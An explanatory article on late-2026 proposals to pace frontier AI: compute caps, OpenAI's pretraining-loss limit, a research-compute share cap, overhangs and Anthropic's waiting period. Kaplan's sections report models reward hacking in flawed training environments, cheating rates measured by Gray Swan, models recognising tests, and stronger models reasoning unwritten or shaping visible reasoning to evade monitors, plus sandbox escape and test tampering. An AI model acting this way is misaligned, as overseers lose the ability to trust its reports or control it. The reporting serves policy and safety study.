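ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, closing half of it is equivalent to having √16 = 4 times the compute.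 This is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is thin, because both estimates rely on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, and the saving varied enormously between tests. The sum also leaves almost no role for Chinese ingenuity. If distillation were worth only two months, better methods would have to account for most of the rest. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) takes roughly that position, arguing that training on American outputs gives reasoning models a useful start but is far from the main source of Chinese progress.

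Scarcity may have encouraged copying as another form of substitution. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven, the newsletter that published *The Imitation Trap*, that the shortage of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own systems to produce training data. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the practice in the company's AI division because it could help a laboratory narrow the gap with its rivals but was unlikely to let it overtake them.

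American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether Chinese progress had depended on copying, because the United States restricted rented chips at about the same time.

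### What carries over to a mutual cap

The 2022 rule measured how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the links on the H800, and DeepSeek recovered most of the lost performance in software within about two years. Developers under an international cap would probably adapt just as well to any flaw in how it measured hardware. They would also look for compute that the cap didn't count, as Chinese companies did when they rented chips abroad, so a treaty would have to cover where a company trains its models as well as what hardware it owns.

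The speed of Chinese progress is a much weaker guide to what would happen under a mutual cap. If the United States and China both stopped at 10^24 operations, neither could keep distilling ever larger models built by the other. Once they had learned all they could from models built before the cap, ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months would be a better estimate of the delay caused by scarce compute than the observed gap of six or seven. Even that figure compares Chinese companies with a leader that kept growing, which neither country could do under a mutual cap.

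The incentives would also differ. Chinese companies have had to compete with rivals that own many times more chips, so they have a strong reason to make up the difference with better methods. A cap that held both sides to the same level would weaken that reason. But a cap on the size of each training run would leave American laboratories with millions of chips for experiments, which Chinese laboratories have never had. With those chips, American laboratories might find efficient methods faster than DeepSeek did, even with less pressure to look for them.

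## Limits on loss, capability and research compute proposed in late 2026

In November and December 2026, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and an independent research group proposed limiting AI development by means other than capping the number of operations in a training run. The proposals would limit how well a model predicts text, how capable the finished model is, how much computation goes into research, or how soon a new model may help build the next one.

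These proposals followed growing doubts about whether training compute identifies the most capable models. Anthropic's McCandlish argued on 4 December that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But a lower threshold helps only temporarily, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

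### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Developers would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

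Researchers calculate loss by giving a model text that it did not see in training and recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p_T*,

*loss* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_T*) / *T*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI measures loss mainly on its own internal code.

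| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | new capabilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki thinks AI could produce a similar rush of discoveries in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A loss limit would apply to those discoveries whether people or AI made them.

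A loss limit's main advantage over a compute cap is that it accounts for algorithmic gains in pretraining, since a better method lowers a model's loss just as a larger run does. Suppose today's methods need 10^26 operations to reach the agreed limit. If methods improve threefold in a year, the same loss takes only 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and a developer who uses more will break the limit. The permitted compute falls without any decision by a regulator. It would fall sixtyfold if methods improved sixtyfold, so nobody has to settle which of the widely differing estimates of algorithmic progress is right. A better method still saves the developer money, but it can't be used to build a base model with a loss below the limit.

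Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in loss as a measure. It does not correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out gains from later training and from reasoning. Developers test on different text, which makes their figures hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can differ between equally good models. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and, with permission, the same test text. For other companies, Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text.

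The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so loss has a floor, and as models approach it, a given reduction in loss corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same reduction removes 55 per cent. Governments or companies choosing a limit would therefore not know how large a gain in intelligence they were allowing.

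### Why a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss curve and describing three problems with using loss as a limit. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

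| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. To stop o3 but allow GPT-4o, the limit would have had to be between 0.902 and 0.904, which would also have allowed o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

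OpenAI's history suggests that a loss limit could miss most of a company's progress. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but hardly affected the company's other models.

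Still, the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is a little unfair to Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI had trained o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3. A loss limit would have prevented that successor by ruling out its base model, so such a limit can restrict later progress even when it permits the strongest current model. How much it restricts progress depends on how far developers can improve a fixed base model, which nobody knows.

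Kaplan's second problem is that developers could manipulate the measure while giving up almost nothing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Navies faced the same temptation under the Washington Treaty, and Japan declared its cruisers lighter than they were.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could evade a limit on loss. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on any text with a Z in it would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch this trick easily, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. They might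 also need to train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would be hard to judge, because a developer might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or to split text into tokens differently.

### Moving effort into reinforcement learning

The third problem is that if a limit covers only pretraining, a company that wants a more capable successor will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in artificial environments. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

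Kaplan also cites automated ratings of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, which fall as Anthropic's pretrained models get larger. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. If larger base models are safer, a loss limit could leave developers with smaller models that have had heavier reinforcement learning. But four models from one company are little evidence, and Kaplan warns that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which might explain part of the fall. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

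Developers can also reduce reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan tested for it in 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. These results suggest that heavy reinforcement learning need not produce a model that cheats often, and that the danger of substitution would vary between companies. A shared limit on loss could therefore have worse effects at the less careful ones.

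OpenAI moved most of its effort into post-training before anyone had proposed a loss limit, so its experience is good evidence that a substitute for better pretraining exists, but not that a limit would make developers improve that substitute faster.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. In October, METR estimated that acceleration at Anthropic. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for models the public can't use. Anthropic says it will share data with OpenAI and others.

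A limit on the finished model's capability would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves in a loss limit. It would also have stopped o3 before GPT-4.5. But a test can reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it, which is why the MIRI researchers chose to limit compute. By contrast, developers can measure loss during pretraining and stop at the limit. Tests also go out of date. Pachocki notes that by GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's time, whereas loss has remained useful.

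The test of evading monitors is directly relevant to Pachocki's milestone. Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when researchers asked it to. Kaplan still thinks separate monitoring models can help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a restricted computer environment or tampering with a test, if developers make the monitors more capable along with the models they monitor.

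### Capping the share of compute used for research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI development might unfold, proposes that AI companies use at most 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Like a cap on training compute, this would limit an input, but a much broader one. This "capabilities" compute includes training runs, experiments with new methods, generating and filtering data, and running AI systems that help with any of these. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

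Each company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the chip type, the hours, the model and whether the results feed into training. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and an independent auditor would verify the totals before the company published them. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. If a company trained on its customers' conversations, the computation that produced those conversations would count too.

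Larsen and Dean give an example of a disclosure in which a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 per cent for other research, 19 per cent for customers and 4 per cent to check for misuse, while 7 per cent sits idle. Other research therefore takes 4 of the 68 percentage points used for research, or about 6 per cent. Anthropic has disclosed little about its own compute, but the proportion is similar. In one week of July 2026, 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

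For such a company, the cap would cut capabilities compute by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3. Because the limit is a share, the permitted amount grows whenever the company buys chips. If its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world supply of AI chips, it makes up a 4.3-fold cut in

ln 4.3 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.2 years

It would therefore always have about as much research compute as it would have had fifteen months earlier without the cap. Using a fuller model, Larsen and Dean similarly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster and would use it to arrange something more durable, such as an international agreement.

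This cap limits how quickly researchers can discover better methods and how large a model they can train with them. Unlike a loss limit, it covers reinforcement learning. But it depends on a judgement about what each job is for. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely, and a company might label a capabilities experiment as safety research or hide some of its chips from the log. They argue that most other limits would need a similar audit, because a company could obey any rule on its declared chips and break it on undeclared ones.

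A share cap also gives a company new reasons to improve its methods and to expand. The company has fewer operations for research, so each one becomes more valuable, and buying chips for customers raises the amount of compute it may use for research.

### What builds up under a limit

A limit can leave developers with chips, methods or models that they are not yet allowed to use to advance the frontier. This overhang would let them move ahead quickly once the limit ended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised this objection to limits on pretraining, since companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues make the same criticism of Pachocki's proposal and add that rivals might steal the unused methods, but they point out that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang.

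| Limit | What it leaves free | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | methods, experiments, number of runs | chips, and methods that work best in larger runs |
| Pretraining loss | reinforcement learning, reasoning | unused pretraining methods and chips |
| Capability of the finished model | cheaper models below the limit | unused methods of every kind |
| Share of compute for research | other uses of chips, total compute | chips that could return to research |
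| Waiting period for new models | research with older models | finished models not yet used in research |

A simple trajectory shows when an overhang cancels a delay. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some index and would gain one point a month without a limit. It would reach a dangerous level of 124 in 24 months. Now suppose governments hold capability at 100 for a year and then drop the limit. Meanwhile, researchers store up a fraction *s* of the progress they would otherwise have made, and developers can use all of it at once when the year ends. For a limit lasting *D* months, the delay is

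*D* × (1 − *s*)

| Progress stored, *s* | Jump after one year | Month when the score reaches 124 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 36 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 6 points | 30 | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 points | 24 | none |
| 1.25 | 15 points | 21 | −3 months |

The jump cancels the delay only if research is as fast under the limit as it would have been without one. The limit brings the dangerous model forward only if it makes research faster (*s* above 1). An overhang is therefore not enough to show that a limit would backfire by hastening dangerous AI. Showing that would also take evidence that the limit speeds up research, and nobody has yet been able to measure such an effect.

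After the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the Soviet Union quickly made up almost all the tests it had delayed, which resembles the third row. But the number of tests is a poor measure of how much Soviet weapons improved.

The value of *s* depends on the limit. Under a loss limit, experiments could continue almost as before, so *s* might be close to 1 for pretraining methods. A cap on research compute should make *s* lower, because researchers would run fewer experiments and make fewer discoveries. Such a cap would also leave chips idle. Putting them to use after the cap ended would not cause an immediate jump, since researchers would still need time to make discoveries with them, but progress might be faster than usual for a while.

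A jump in capability can do harm even when it comes no earlier than that capability would have without a limit. In the table's third row, nobody can study models scoring between 101 and 111, because the best model goes straight from 100 to 112. If the dangerous level were 110 instead of 124, the limit would delay reaching it from month 10 to month 12 but remove ten months of experience with increasingly capable models. The two extra months help if safety researchers mainly need time, but may not make up for the lost experience if they need to practise on models close to the dangerous one.

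Governments could also relax the limit gradually. If they let the permitted score rise by one point a month after the first year, the best model reaches 124 in month 36, however much progress researchers have accumulated but not used. This keeps the full twelve-month delay but leaves a stock of unused methods, which a company that broke the agreement or a thief who stole them could use at any time.

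Larsen and colleagues conclude that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They support Pachocki's proposal on balance, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, and would like it much more if it also restricted research into pretraining methods. They worry more about post-training. Today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and that AI could probably build a more capable successor despite a loss limit.

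### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recommends a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. They could still train the model and sell it once it met any other safety rules.

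Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. During that time, the company may use a new frontier model for alignment, security and other safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run, planned for November, by six weeks or more to strengthen security and alignment first.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

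| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The first milestone is delayed by about one waiting period, because research always uses models that much older. The later milestone is delayed further because each delayed model also delays the ones it would have helped build. The 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

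Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so it could lead to the kind of dispute that arose over the SS-25 missile and the 5 per cent rule. A company could improve its research model in many small steps, none of them significant by itself. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one to complete a waiting period, but would need a measure of capability that both sides accepted.

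Lifland's model gives a much smaller effect for the pretraining delay. Postponing the run by six weeks sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the formula above, a delay of 2.5 days out of 42 means *s* is about 0.94. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and then use almost all of that progress in the later run.

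Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. In October, its prospectus mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month, before Amodei presented the delay as a step towards his principles. Amodei has also proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees, and those evaluators could check both measures.

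### A limit relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a more lasting limit. They would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

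Altman and Brockman favour basing thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations, and think that passing the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the models. They give no figure for that threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Under Pachocki's limit, developers could move on once they met a technical condition, which might happen within a few years. Altman and Brockman also leave a question to society that good monitoring alone would not answer.

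### Whether to pause instead

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

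Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

The two disagree most about how long safety will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland's impression is that he expects this to take little international coordination. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far will take many years of slower progress. With a lead of six or seven months, the United States could adopt a 90-day waiting period by itself, but it could not slow down for several years without China's agreement or much stronger ways of restraining China.

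The United States may have more room to slow down than its measured lead over China suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would also slow down, with fewer new American models and methods to learn from. Each further step in capability also takes several times more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose comparatively little ground. On this view, caps on compute or on AI's role in research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Longer delays before the public release of new models might even preserve the lead, although they would not slow research inside the companies.

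Qian doubts that a larger lead would settle the matter, because nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. American officials might keep using any extra lead as a reason to push for a bigger one.
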